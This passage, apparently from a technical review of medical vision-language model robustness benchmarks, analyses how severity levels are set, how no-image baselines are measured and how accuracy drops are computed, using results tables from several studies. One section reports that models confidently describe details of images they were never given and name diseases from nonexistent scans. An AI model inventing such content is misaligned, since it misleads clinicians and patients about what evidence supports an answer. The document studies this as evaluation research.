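Reaching a target of 0.75 requires noise of about 0.083 (21 grey levels out of 255) on the textured patch, but only about 0.031 (8 grey levels) on a smooth patch with $\sigma_x^2 = 0.001$. Both count as level 3, although the textured patch has 2.7 times as much noise. A pathology slide is textured almost everywhere, while a chest X-ray has large smooth areas, so the same severity level probably adds much more noise to the slide.

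The amount of uniform background in an image also affects how much noise a severity level adds. Suppose half of an image is textured tissue and the other half is uniform background. The background loses similarity so quickly that noise of about 0.028 lowers the average to 0.75, while the tissue alone still scores 0.96. If the background were cropped out, the search would settle on noise of 0.083 for the same tissue. Brain MRI images often have a wide black margin, so their noise levels may be milder than the severity label suggests.

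Other degradations behave differently. The table lists SSIM scores for single patches, calculated with the full formula, and the MedFM-Robust level each score would fall into.

| Change | Patch | SSIM | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.031 | textured ($\sigma_x^2 = 0.01$) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Noise of 0.031 | smooth ($\sigma_x^2 = 0.001$) | 0.75 | 3 |
| Noise of 0.083 | smooth ($\sigma_x^2 = 0.001$) | 0.30 | below all bands |
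| Blur that removes all detail | textured ($\sigma_x^2 = 0.01$) | 0.08 | below all bands |
| Blur that removes all detail | very smooth ($\sigma_x^2 = 0.0001$) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Shift by one pixel | stripes repeating every 8 pixels ($\sigma_x^2 = 0.01$) | 0.72 | 3 |
| Brightening by 0.3 | smooth, average brightness 0.4 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Darkening by 0.3 | smooth, average brightness 0.4 | 0.47 | below all bands |

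The fifth row is the most worrying for medical questions. In a patch with a variance of 0.0001, grey values typically differ from their mean by only two or three levels out of 255, as they might around a faint shadow in a lung. A blur can erase that shadow and the patch still scores 0.90, because $C_2$ is larger than the patch's variance and dominates the fraction. Averaging over the whole image hides the loss further. A lesion 20 pixels wide covers about 0.15% of a 512 × 512 image, so erasing it lowers the overall SSIM by less than 0.01.

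SSIM can overstate the damage done by shifts and rotations because it compares two images position by position. A one-pixel shift loses almost no information but can lower the SSIM of a finely striped pattern to 0.72. Rotating an image by one degree moves a point 200 pixels from the centre by about 3.5 pixels. Cui and colleagues include rotation, scaling and translation among their general types, so a "level 3" translation of a finely textured image could be too small for any reader to notice.

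The program stores the parameters it finds so that it need not search again, but it is unclear from the paper whether it searches once per image or reuses one image's values on others. If it searches once per image, the strength of the noise varies between images, as described above. If it reuses values, the strength is constant, but some images will fall outside the band. Cui and colleagues also note that some degradations never become severe enough for level 5, in which case the search stops after a maximum number of tries. Their formula for the average drop at a level still divides by the full number of types, without adjusting for those that fell short.

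SSIM orders the severity levels sensibly on average. In the segmentation tests, damage grew steadily with the level. For models retrained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, the loss of overlap with the correct outline rose from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity. A higher level usually means more damage, but two degradations at the same level may not be equally harmful.

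### Expert thresholds

Liu and colleagues showed three board-certified radiologists a continuous range of strengths for each type of degradation, and the radiologists marked two thresholds. L0 is the clean image, L1 is the highest strength at which the diagnostic features stay intact, and L2 is the strength at which a diagnosis is difficult but still feasible.

When severity levels are defined by how well a radiologist can read the degraded image, a model that fails at L1 has failed on an image in which an expert could still see everything needed. Levels defined by a noise setting or an SSIM band don't establish this. In principle, radiologist-based levels also make different degradations comparable, because L2 blur and L2 noise should impair a radiologist's reading equally.

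Several problems weaken the comparison in practice. A threshold depends on what the radiologist is looking for, since blur that leaves a fracture visible may hide a small nodule. But MedQ-Deg indexes its settings only by degradation type and level, which suggests that all images, from X-rays to skin photographs, get the same blur width at each level. Three of the seven modalities are also outside a radiologist's usual work: pathologists read tissue slides, dermatologists look at skin lesions, and gastroenterologists and surgeons do most endoscopy. Liu and colleagues do not report the values they chose, how far the three radiologists agreed, or how the radiologists' answers were combined.

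A second check partly makes up for this. The same number of radiologists reviewed the finished items one by one and removed those with a wrong severity label, those whose L2 image had no diagnostic content left, and those whose L2 image looked the same as the clean one. These and other exclusions, such as questions that a model could answer from the text alone, removed 8.3% of the items. Removing the L2 images with no diagnostic content makes the accuracy drop at L2 smaller, while removing those that looked clean makes it larger. The review had no matching rule for L1 images that looked clean.

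### A dense ladder

When a benchmark has only two degraded levels, its results depend heavily on where its makers set them. Hao and Floresca avoid much of this dependence by using 15 steps, from the clean image at step 0 to a completely black one at step 14. They tested MedGemma on noise and blur separately, using questions from VQA-RAD, retinal photographs from APTOS and photographs of pigmented skin lesions from the public HAM10000 collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at selected steps. All rows start at 100% because of the filter for correct and confident answers.

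| Images | Degradation | Step 0 | Step 4 | Step 7 | Step 10 | Step 14 (black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | noise | 100.0 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| APTOS | blur | 100.0 | 93.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HAM10000 | noise | 100.0 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| HAM10000 | blur | 100.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| VQA-RAD | noise | 100.0 | 94.5 | 76.6 | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| VQA-RAD | blur | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.2 | 32.8 | 63.3 |

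Hao and Floresca summarize each row by a breaking step, the first step at which the share of answers that are both correct and confident falls to or below the share of the most common answer in the sample. On VQA-RAD, half of the sampled answers are "yes" and half "no", so the limit is 50%, the score of a model that always gives the same answer. The breaking step was 8 for noise and 7 for blur on VQA-RAD, 4 and 7 on APTOS, and 3 and 5 on HAM10000.

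When Hao and Floresca resampled the same items, the breaking step stayed within one step of the reported value at least 99.4% of the time, and four different draws of random noise gave identical results. The definition of the breaking step matters far more. On HAM10000 with noise, counting all correct answers instead of only the confident ones moves the breaking step from 3 to 10. Setting the limit to the share of the most common answer among all items that qualified, before the researchers balanced the classes, moves it to 1.

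Even with more severity steps, a benchmark's designers must still choose how far apart to space them. Noise and blur at the same step number are not necessarily equal in strength, as Hao and Floresca themselves point out, so steps 4 and 7 on APTOS do not show that MedGemma copes better with blur than with noise. The last step replaces the image altogether and shows how the model answers without it. More steps also require more computation. Running 40 models on fifteen steps for each of the 18 degradation types in MedQ-Deg would take several times as many model runs as its three levels.

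### Human ratings and human performance

The remaining method is to derive the levels from the responses of people who either rate how bad a degraded image looks or try to do the task with it. CHAOS, a benchmark of degraded charts, based its severity levels on a study with human readers. DistortBench, which tests whether models can recognize distortions in photographs, took its levels from KADID-10k, an older collection of 81 photographs with 25 types of distortion at five levels each. Crowd workers had rated the quality of every distorted image in KADID-10k.

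Ratings and task performance can disagree, especially in medicine. A viewer may rate a grainy CT slice poorly even though a large tumour is plainly visible, and rate a smooth, slightly blurred slice highly even though the blur has hidden a small nodule. Task performance is the better basis for a question-answering benchmark. Level 1 could be the strength at which readers still answer 95% as many questions correctly as on clean images, level 2 the strength at which they answer 85% as many, and so on. Each level would then represent the same loss of accuracy for human readers across all types of degradation. This would require many expert readings for every type of image and question, since crowd workers cannot interpret a brain scan. None of the five medical benchmarks sets its levels this way. The radiologists' thresholds in MedQ-Deg come closest, but they are based on the doctors' judgment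 of when diagnosis becomes hard, not on how often the doctors were right.

### Equal labels, unequal damage

VLM-RobustBench is the broadest test of whether severity labels predict difficulty, although its images are not medical scans. Saxena and colleagues used 42 types of degradation at three levels each, plus seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 settings. Their main comparison tests nine models on 869 questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depend more on reasoning.

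Glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass would, shows the clearest mismatch between severity level and accuracy drop. At its low level, it lowered the models' MMBench accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, while darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness, the high level, lowered it by only 1.6. Strong JPEG compression reduced it by about 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Turning the image upside down destroys no information but lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 degradations caused at their high level.

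The Qwen models lost less accuracy at higher levels of glass blur, dropping 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at mid and 4.1 at high. Saxena and colleagues read this as evidence that different things are difficult for models than for people. Another possible cause is how the levels were set. The only setting listed for glass blur is the width of the blur, which grows from 0.5 to 1.3. If the program scrambles the pixels equally far at every level, a wider blur would smooth over the jagged result and make the picture easier to read, so the levels would be partly in the wrong order. Nobody rated the images or measured their similarity to the originals, so the results can't show whether the cause is a surprising weakness in the models or a badly ordered scale.

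Across all degradation types, Saxena and colleagues counted how often accuracy dropped more at the low level than at mid, or more at mid than at high. This happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If the three drops were in random order, it would happen in five cases out of six, or 83%, so the levels give some information about the size of the drop on both benchmarks. The average rank correlation between level and drop was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

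Chance probably explains some of the cases where accuracy drops do not increase with severity. At low severity on MMBench, accuracy fell by no more than one point or rose in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and degradation type. One question is worth about 0.12 points, so when all three drops are close to zero, a single answer can reverse their order. Large drops follow the severity levels much more closely, with drops of more than 10 points in 2 of 378 combinations at low severity, 9 at mid and 38 at high. Severity is therefore a reasonable guide to the size of the drop within most degradation types, but it is not reliable for comparing different types.

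Severity labels are also unreliable between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues call L1 "mild" and L2 "severe", and their 40 models lost an average of 1.9% of their clean accuracy at L1 and 9.4% at L2. In the earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, models at the "weak" level lost 3.3% on brain MRI, 9.1% on OCT and 10.5% on chest X-rays. That study defines a weakly degraded image as partly obscured yet interpretable, which is closer to L2, where diagnosis is hard but feasible, than to L1. When "weak" is matched with L2, the losses on OCT and X-rays look much the same in both benchmarks, although this could be a coincidence because the models and questions differ. Matching "weak" with "mild" would make the models in the earlier study look far more fragile.

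### Degrading before or after resizing

Vision-language models resize images before processing them. MedGemma, for example, resizes them to 896 × 896 pixels. A benchmark can degrade the original file and let the model resize it, or resize the image first and then degrade it. The same severity setting gives different results depending on the order.

Resizing an image before it reaches the model can change how severe its degradation is. When images are resized to 896 pixels across, a blur 6 pixels wide shrinks to 2 pixels if the original was 2,688 pixels across and grows to 12 if it was 448. Reducing an image to a third of its width also averages about nine pixels into one, which cuts independent noise to a third of its strength. The noise in the textured patch would fall from 0.083 to about 0.028. If the patch's texture is coarse enough to survive the reduction, its SSIM would rise from 0.75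 to about 0.96, and an image the benchmark labels level 3 would reach the model at level 1.

Hao and Floresca degraded the original files in their main experiment, then repeated it with images they had first resized to 896 pixels. Each of the six breaking steps moved by one or two.

| Images | Degradation | Breaking step, degraded before resizing | Breaking step, degraded after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
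| APTOS | noise | 4 | 3 |
| APTOS | blur | 7 | 5 |
| HAM10000 | noise | 3 | 4 |
| HAM10000 | blur | 5 | 6 |
| VQA-RAD | noise | 8 | 6 |
| VQA-RAD | blur | 7 | 8 |

The changes do not all go in the same direction, so there is no simple correction. Under both noise and blur, answers about skin photographs broke down sooner than answers about retinal photographs when the images were degraded before resizing, but later when they were degraded after it. Image size would explain this reversal. Most of the retinal photographs (APTOS) are larger than 896 pixels, so resizing softened the damage to them, while the skin photographs (HAM10000) are smaller, so resizing magnified it. The VQA-RAD results fit this explanation less well because they moved in opposite directions for noise and blur. Hao and Floresca advise treating comparisons between datasets as approximate.

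Images can be degraded before or after they are resized, and neither order is wrong. Degrading the original file imitates a fault in the camera or scanner, which also occurs before any resizing. Degrading the resized image gives the model the same damage whatever the size of the file, which is fairer for comparing datasets. Comparing models is harder because their input sizes differ. Liu and colleagues gave 40 models the same degraded files, but a model that shrinks its input more removes more of the noise and fine detail. Some of the difference in robustness between models could come from resizing alone, and the paper does not report input sizes or the order of operations.

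### Is there a cliff?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their three levels that there is a "cliff effect", in which models stay fairly stable up to a certain threshold of degradation and then suffer a "catastrophic collapse". The table shows the overall accuracy of a few of their models, and the last row is the plain average over all 40.

| Model | L0 (%) | L1 (%) | Drop at L1 (points) | L2 (%) | Drop at L2 (points) |
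|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.04 | 72.46 | 1.58 | 68.63 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.39 | 69.93 | 1.46 | 65.20 | 6.19 |
| GPT-5 | 70.27 | 69.09 | 1.18 | 64.30 | 5.97 |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 70.04 | 70.20 | −0.16 | 65.40 | 4.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.03 | 58.91 | 2.12 | 52.45 | 8.58 |
| BAGEL-7B | 48.30 | 45.17 | 3.13 | 39.92 | 8.38 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 45.29 | 45.23 | 0.06 | 42.17 | 3.12 |
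| Average of 40 models | 61.52 | 60.35 | 1.17 | 55.74 | 5.78 |

The pattern behind the claim held for all 40 models, which each lost more accuracy between L1 and L2 than between the clean images and L1. At L1, 32 models had lost between 0 and 2 points, five had lost more and three had gained slightly. At L2, all of them had lost between 3.1 and 8.6 points. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, though, since the average model kept about nine tenths of its clean accuracy even at L2.

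A larger second drop also does not show that there is a cliff. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line, by one point for every 0.01 of added noise. If L1 has noise of 0.012 and L2 has noise of 0.058, the drops are 1.2 and 5.8 points, almost exactly the averages in the table. The second drop is larger only because L2 is about five times as far from the clean image as L1. This spacing is not unusual. In VLM-RobustBench, the high level of Gaussian noise is five times the low one. Liu and colleagues do not publish their settings, so readers cannot check whether accuracy falls in a straight line.

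The choice of unit can also create or remove a bend in the accuracy curve. CT noise doubles each time the dose falls to a quarter, so if accuracy fell steadily with noise, a graph of accuracy against dose would slope gently at first and steeply near zero dose. The levels L0, L1 and L2 have no unit, so a steeper slope from L1 to L2 than from L0 to L1 has no physical meaning.

The radiologists' definitions also make a small initial drop in accuracy likely. Diagnostic features remain intact up to L1, so a model that uses them should lose little accuracy there. Experts begin to struggle at L2, and it would be surprising if model accuracy did not fall there too. On this interpretation, the results show that model accuracy roughly follows expert judgment of image quality, which is a useful but different finding.

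The dense ladder gives a clearer picture and shows both gradual and steep declines. With blurred retinal photographs, MedGemma answered 93.0% of the selected items correctly at step 4 but only 7.4% at step 7, which looks like a sudden drop. With noise on VQA-RAD, accuracy fell gradually, from 94.5% at step 4 to 76.6% at step 7 and 48.4% at step 10. These results cover only one model, and the steps again have no common unit. They suggest that accuracy drops suddenly for some combinations of image and degradation, but they do not support a single threshold across models and tasks.

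Establishing a cliff in MedQ-Deg, where accuracy holds steady and then drops sharply, would require testing the same questions at perhaps ten degradation strengths between the clean image and a point beyond L2. Each strength would need to be stated in a physical unit, such as noise variance or number of CT angles. Testing radiologists on the same questions at the same strengths would show whether the models fail at milder degradation than people do.

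## Can the question still be answered, and was the image needed?

An accuracy drop can make a model look less robust or more robust than it is. If a blur completely erases a small lung nodule, no reader could find it, so a model that misses it has not failed a test of robustness. A model can also get a question right with any image, however poor, when the wording gives away the answer, so its steady score is not evidence of robustness. Benchmark makers therefore need to check that the degraded image still contains the answer and that the model needed an image to find it.

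### When the evidence is gone

A blur that hides a small nodule may still leave an X-ray easy to recognize as an X-ray, so the same image can make one question impossible and leave another easy. The impossible questions cause a drop that no model can avoid. Suppose a degradation destroys the evidence for a share $u$ of the questions, so that the model can only guess at them. If it answered a share $a$ of them correctly on clean images, and a guess succeeds with probability $g$, overall accuracy falls by

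$$u\,(a - g)$$

If degradation makes a tenth of the questions unanswerable, a model with 80% clean accuracy that guesses among four options on those questions would lose 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.25), or 5.5 points. If its total drop were 6 points, only 0.5 points would come from questions that were still answerable.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove such questions from MedQ-Deg through the radiologists' review, which eliminated about 8.3% of the items. The radiologists worked independently and judged each degraded image together with its question, so a blurred X-ray could be kept with a question about modality but discarded with a question about a nodule.

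Removing that many pairs can change the result considerably. The 40 models averaged 61.5% on clean images and lost an average of 3.5 points across the two degraded levels. If all the discarded pairs had been unanswerable and had four options each, leaving them in would have raised the average drop to about 6.2 points. The true effect must be smaller, since the radiologists also discarded pairs for other reasons.

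A weakness of the review is that the radiologists judged whether someone could answer the questions but did not have to answer them. They must also have seen the clean images, because they removed degraded images that looked no different from the clean ones. Someone who knows where a nodule is will find its faint remains more easily than someone who starts with the blurred image. The review could therefore approve an image even if most readers would miss the feature needed to answer the question.

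The alternative is to measure how many degraded items people answer correctly. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (WACV 2026) did this for everyday images, using 18 types of image degradation and 18 ways of garbling the question, such as typos and swapped words. Human annotators answered roughly 80% of the items correctly, which is good evidence that most were still answerable. The study also attributes the remaining 20% to the degradations. That is right only if the same people would have answered nearly all the clean items correctly, but the question set includes counting tasks and trick questions, which people sometimes get wrong even without degradation.

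Human accuracy is most useful as a reference when it is measured on both the clean and the degraded items. If radiologists fall from 90% to 84% while a model falls from 80% to 70% on the same items, only 4 of the model's 10 lost points suggest a weakness of the model. A model may still exceed human accuracy, because software can use differences in grey level that are too small for the eye to see. An X-ray that looks almost black to a radiologist may still hold most of its information for a model.

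The main requirement is expert time. At one minute per reading, three readers would need about 1,245 hours in total for all 24,894 items in MedQ-Deg. A random sample of 500 items would take about 50 hours, with three readers for the clean version and three others for the degraded one. The groups must be separate because anyone who has seen the clean image may remember it.

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of answerability by deliberately breaking the evidence. For example, it gives models medical questions with a false premise, or with an image corrupted in the region that the answer depends on. Radiologists drew boxes around these regions and wrote the correct answers and the refusal options. The benchmark has 300 cases and 2,556 multiple-choice probes. It measures abstention more than robustness, because the safe response is to refuse once the evidence is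 gone. The boxes would also be useful in a degradation benchmark, since they would show whether a pasted bubble or a streak covers the evidence or only the background.

### Accuracy without the image

Researchers test whether a model needed the image by repeating the questions with the image removed or replaced by a blank one. The resulting accuracy is the no-image baseline. It is usually higher than the guessing rate because the question may mention the patient's age and symptoms, some options may be implausible, and some answers are more common than others. The baseline is also an approximate floor for the degradation test. If a model scores 60% without images, its accuracy should not normally fall far below 60% even when a degradation destroys every image.

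In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) measured this floor on 233 questions from Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiologists. Each question had five options and one to four images, and about a tenth of the questions required two correct choices. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | With images | Without images | Difference (questions) |
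|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 168 (72%) | 156 (67%) | +12 |
| o4-mini | 163 (70%) | 151 (65%) | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162 (70%) | 137 (59%) | +25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 155 (67%) | 138 (59%) | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 (61%) | 129 (55%) | +12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 (55%) | 132 (57%) | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 121 (52%) | 113 (48%) | +8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 (42%) | 102 (44%) | −5 |

The difference was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. A degradation benchmark made from these questions would make o3 look very robust, since o3 lost only 5 points when the images were removed. The models in MedQ-Deg lost more than that on average at the higher severity level, where the images were still usable.

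How much the images helped also depended on their type. For MRI questions, the eight models together gave 330 correct answers without images and 382 with them, out of 632. For CT, the total rose only from 454 to 472, out of 856. For nuclear medicine, which images a radioactive tracer in the body, it fell from 273 to 265, out of 408. Since these models did no better with nuclear medicine images than without them, a small drop in accuracy when those images are blurred would not show how well the models cope with blur.

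*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) ran the same comparison on newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of accuracy with images, and the medical benchmarks were at the high end. The paper also reports that, in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

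The paper's own counts do not fully support that last claim. For the 2,000 image questions of MedXpertQA, one of the three sources of MedQ-Deg, they give these accuracies:

| Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Added by the images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 66 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 66 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 78 | 40 |

Guessing would give 20%. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them. Adding the images raised its score by slightly more than it had scored on the text alone. Newer models do not necessarily rely more on the text.

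Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading commercial models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Accuracy without images can therefore exceed human accuracy when the text contains patterns that a model can learn. For the same reason, medical models trained on part of a question set may score well on the rest even without the images.

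The task format also affects how much a degradation can lower scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave ten models the clinical histories of 720 patients and asked for five ranked diagnoses, with no options to choose from. Two radiologists graded the diagnoses from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written them. Adding key images selected by radiologists raised every model's average score, by between 19.8% and 139.2%. Open-ended tasks like this leave more room for scores to fall when images are degraded, but they need expert graders, and no model averaged above 1.5 out of 3.

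### Removing questions that do not need the image

Benchmark makers could discard every question that a model can answer without the image, but these questions are hard to identify. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, a procedure they call B-Clean. It removed 74% of the MedXpertQA questions, a far larger share than the radiologists removed from MedQ-Deg.

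B-Clean removes too many questions. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions, even if every question required the image. The questions that survive are also unusual, because all three models answered them wrongly from the text alone. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images on the remaining questions from MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned sets only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

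Human reviewers asked to remove questions that can be answered without the image would probably remove too few. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which open models gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image. They then had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the image to answer, and it judged that this was so in 2,909 of the 2,969 VQA-RAD cases. A reviewer who agreed with GPT-5-mini would have kept nearly all of these questions, even though removing the image had not changed the models' answers. The evidence is indirect, since no people made the judgments, the repeated answers were not always right, and two answers to a yes/no question often agree by chance.

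Researchers can avoid both errors by keeping all the questions and publishing the no-image baseline beside the other scores, but few appear to do so. A 2026 review by Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, lists the lack of checks on whether answers depend on the image among the largest gaps in how these models are evaluated.

### Correct answers to a black image

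The severity scale in Hao and Floresca ends with a black image, which serves as a no-image baseline. Of MedGemma's 128 initially correct answers on VQA-RAD, 37 stayed correct as noise increased up to the black image, and 34 of these were "No". Under blur, 32 stayed correct, and 28 of these were "No".

Since the sample was evenly split between "Yes" and "No", the imbalance comes from the model, which tended to answer "No" when little of the image was visible. Hao and Floresca rightly do not count these cases as robust. The tendency depends on the order of the options. On 120 clean images, MedGemma answered "No" to 65.8% of the questions with the options in their original order, and "Yes" to 77.5% of the same questions with the order reversed.

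Some wrong answers became right again when a black image replaced the degraded one. Under noise, 42 answers recovered, but only 2 did if the black image is excluded. As a result, MedGemma scored 63.3% on the black image, about 15 points more than at step 10 of the noise scale, so accuracy without an image is not a strict lower bound.

The other two image collections show how much the baseline depends on the answer options. For all 346 skin photographs, MedGemma answered the black image with option A, actinic keratosis (a precancerous skin condition), which was correct for 64 of them (18.5%). For all 256 retinal photographs, it declined to answer, for a baseline of 0%. When Hao and Floresca removed the option to decline, it chose the same letter every time and scored 25%.

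### The share of the image's benefit that is lost

With a no-image baseline, the drop can be compared with what the image contributed in the first place:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{degraded}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on the same questions. Suppose a model scores 70% on clean images, 65% on degraded images and 60% without images. Clean images add 10 points to its accuracy, and degradation removes 5 of them, or half. A second model has the same clean and degraded scores but scores 30% without images, so it loses 5 of 40 points, or an eighth. The ordinary accuracy drop is 5 points for both, which makes them look equally robust. Correcting for guessing would not separate them either, because it subtracts the same fixed rate from both.

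Hao and Floresca's study of MedGemma on VQA-RAD, where clean accuracy is 100% by design, provides an example of this calculation. At step 7 of the noise scale, the model answered 76.6% of questions correctly and had lost 64% of the image's benefit. At step 10 it had lost 141%, so it was less accurate with the degraded image than with no image.

The result becomes unstable when the image contributes little. For o3 on the Japanese examination, the denominator is 12 questions, so changing three answers moves the result by 25 percentage points. For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the denominator is negative, so the result is meaningless.

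How researchers remove the image also matters. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) compared a plain grey image with no image, using 100 questions from each of four medical sets. They tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three versions of it with further training, including their own, CORAL. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last two columns give the image's benefit in percentage points.

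| Model | Real image | Grey image | No image | Benefit over grey | Benefit over none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Trained further on medical text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 11.5 | 9.3 |
| Trained further on medical images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

All four models depend on the real image to about the same extent when the comparison is a grey image. When the comparison is no image, the original model depends on the real image more than five times as much as the version trained on medical images does. If a degradation lowered the original model's accuracy to 50%, the model would lose half of the accuracy it gains from the image by one measure and 30% by the other. A grey image is probably the better comparison for a degradation benchmark because the model still receives an image in the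 usual format, but reporting both would show how much the result depends on the choice.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on most kinds of question than when they left the image out without comment. Hirano and colleagues told their models that there would be no images. If they hadn't, o3 might have scored higher than 67%, which would have made the apparent benefit of the images even smaller.

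A more serious problem is that a model may reach its answers differently when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked several leading models 200 questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked for a diagnosis from a nonexistent scan, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or pointed out that the image was missing. If a model answers from imagined scans, its no-image baseline will therefore be higher on a question set with many diseased patients.

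Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models without an image may infer the answer from the text or form an internal representation of the missing image. To look for this difference, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models while the image was present. On VQA-RAD, the classifiers predicted with 72% to 75% accuracy whether an answer would stay the same without the image. Classifiers that received only the words of the answer reached 59% to 62%. This suggests that the activations carry some information about reliance on the image, but it does not establish two separate mechanisms, and the researchers call their account a hypothesis. If it is right, the 60% in the worked example is not simply the part of the 70% that came from the text.

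Net figures also don't show how many answers change. Hirano and colleagues compared o3's runs with and without images question by question, using an exact statistical test, and reported a p-value of 0.126. With a net gain of 12 questions, that value is only possible if the runs differed on 52 questions, of which o3 got 32 right only with the images and 20 right only without them. The images, together with random variation between runs, therefore affected more than four times as many answers as the net gain suggests. If the images were degraded, o3 could get many of the 32 wrong and many of the 20 right, and overall accuracy would hardly change. Tracking the 32 separately would reveal the loss, provided that repeated runs had first been used to remove the questions o3 got right by luck.

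## How is the drop from clean accuracy calculated?

Every benchmark starts with clean accuracy minus degraded accuracy. Benchmark makers then divide this drop by different quantities, and the choice of divisor can decide which model looks most robust. In the formulas below, $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{degraded}}$ are accuracies on the same questions, $g$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, and an error rate $E$ is 1 minus the accuracy.

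| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | $A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{degraded}}$ | How many more questions in 100 does the model get wrong? |
| Relative drop | $(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{degraded}}) / A_{\text{clean}}$ | How large is the loss compared with the clean score? |
| Retention | $A_{\text{degraded}} / A_{\text{clean}}$ | How much of the clean score is left? |
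| Chance-corrected drop | $(A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{degraded}}) / (A_{\text{clean}} - g)$ | How much of the margin over guessing is gone? |
| Corruption error | $E_{\text{degraded}} / E_{\text{degraded}}^{\text{ref}}$ | How many errors does the model make on degraded images, compared with a reference model? |
| Relative corruption error | $(E_{\text{degraded}} - E_{\text{clean}}) / (E_{\text{degraded}}^{\text{ref}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}})$ | How many errors does degradation add, compared with a reference model? |
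| Worst-case drop | largest absolute drop over all settings | How bad is the worst condition tested? |
| Severe-failure rate | share of settings with a drop above $0.1\,A_{\text{clean}}$ | How often is the drop large? |

### Absolute and relative drops

Cui and colleagues report absolute drops in MedFM-Robust. At each severity level $s$, they average the drop over the set $P$ of degradation types in a category:

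$$\Delta^{(s)} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left( A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{degraded}}^{(p,s)} \right)$$

An absolute drop is easy to interpret, since 6 points means 6 more wrong answers per 100 questions. But a 6-point drop is a larger share of 30% than of 90%, so Cheng and colleagues use the relative drop to compare tasks with different clean accuracies. In their worked example, GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting brain tumours falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when they add weak noise, a relative drop of 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%. Retention is the share of clean accuracy that remains, here 71.4%.

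The example also shows how the relative drop can understate a loss. Half the brain scans in that study are normal and half show a tumour, so random guessing would score 0.5. A model that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 has lost all of its measured ability to tell the two apart, yet its relative drop is only 28.6%.

### Correcting for guessing

The chance-corrected drop follows from a simple model of test-taking. Suppose a model can really answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy is then

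$$A = k + (1-k)\,g, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{A - g}{1 - g}$$

The relative fall in $k$ equals the chance-corrected drop because the factor $1-g$ cancels. If every question has $n$ options, $g$ is $1/n$, and if the number of options varies, $g$ is the average of $1/n$ over the questions. For example, a set that is half yes/no questions and half four-option questions has a $g$ of 37.5%.

The correction makes a large difference for the weak artefacts in Cheng and colleagues' study. The table uses their published mean accuracies and mean relative drops, and the last two columns follow from these with $g = 0.5$.

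| Images | Clean accuracy | Relative drop | Absolute drop (points) | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.645 | 3.34% | 2.2 | 15% |
| OCT | 0.602 | 9.06% | 5.5 | 53% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.604 | 10.46% | 6.3 | 61% |

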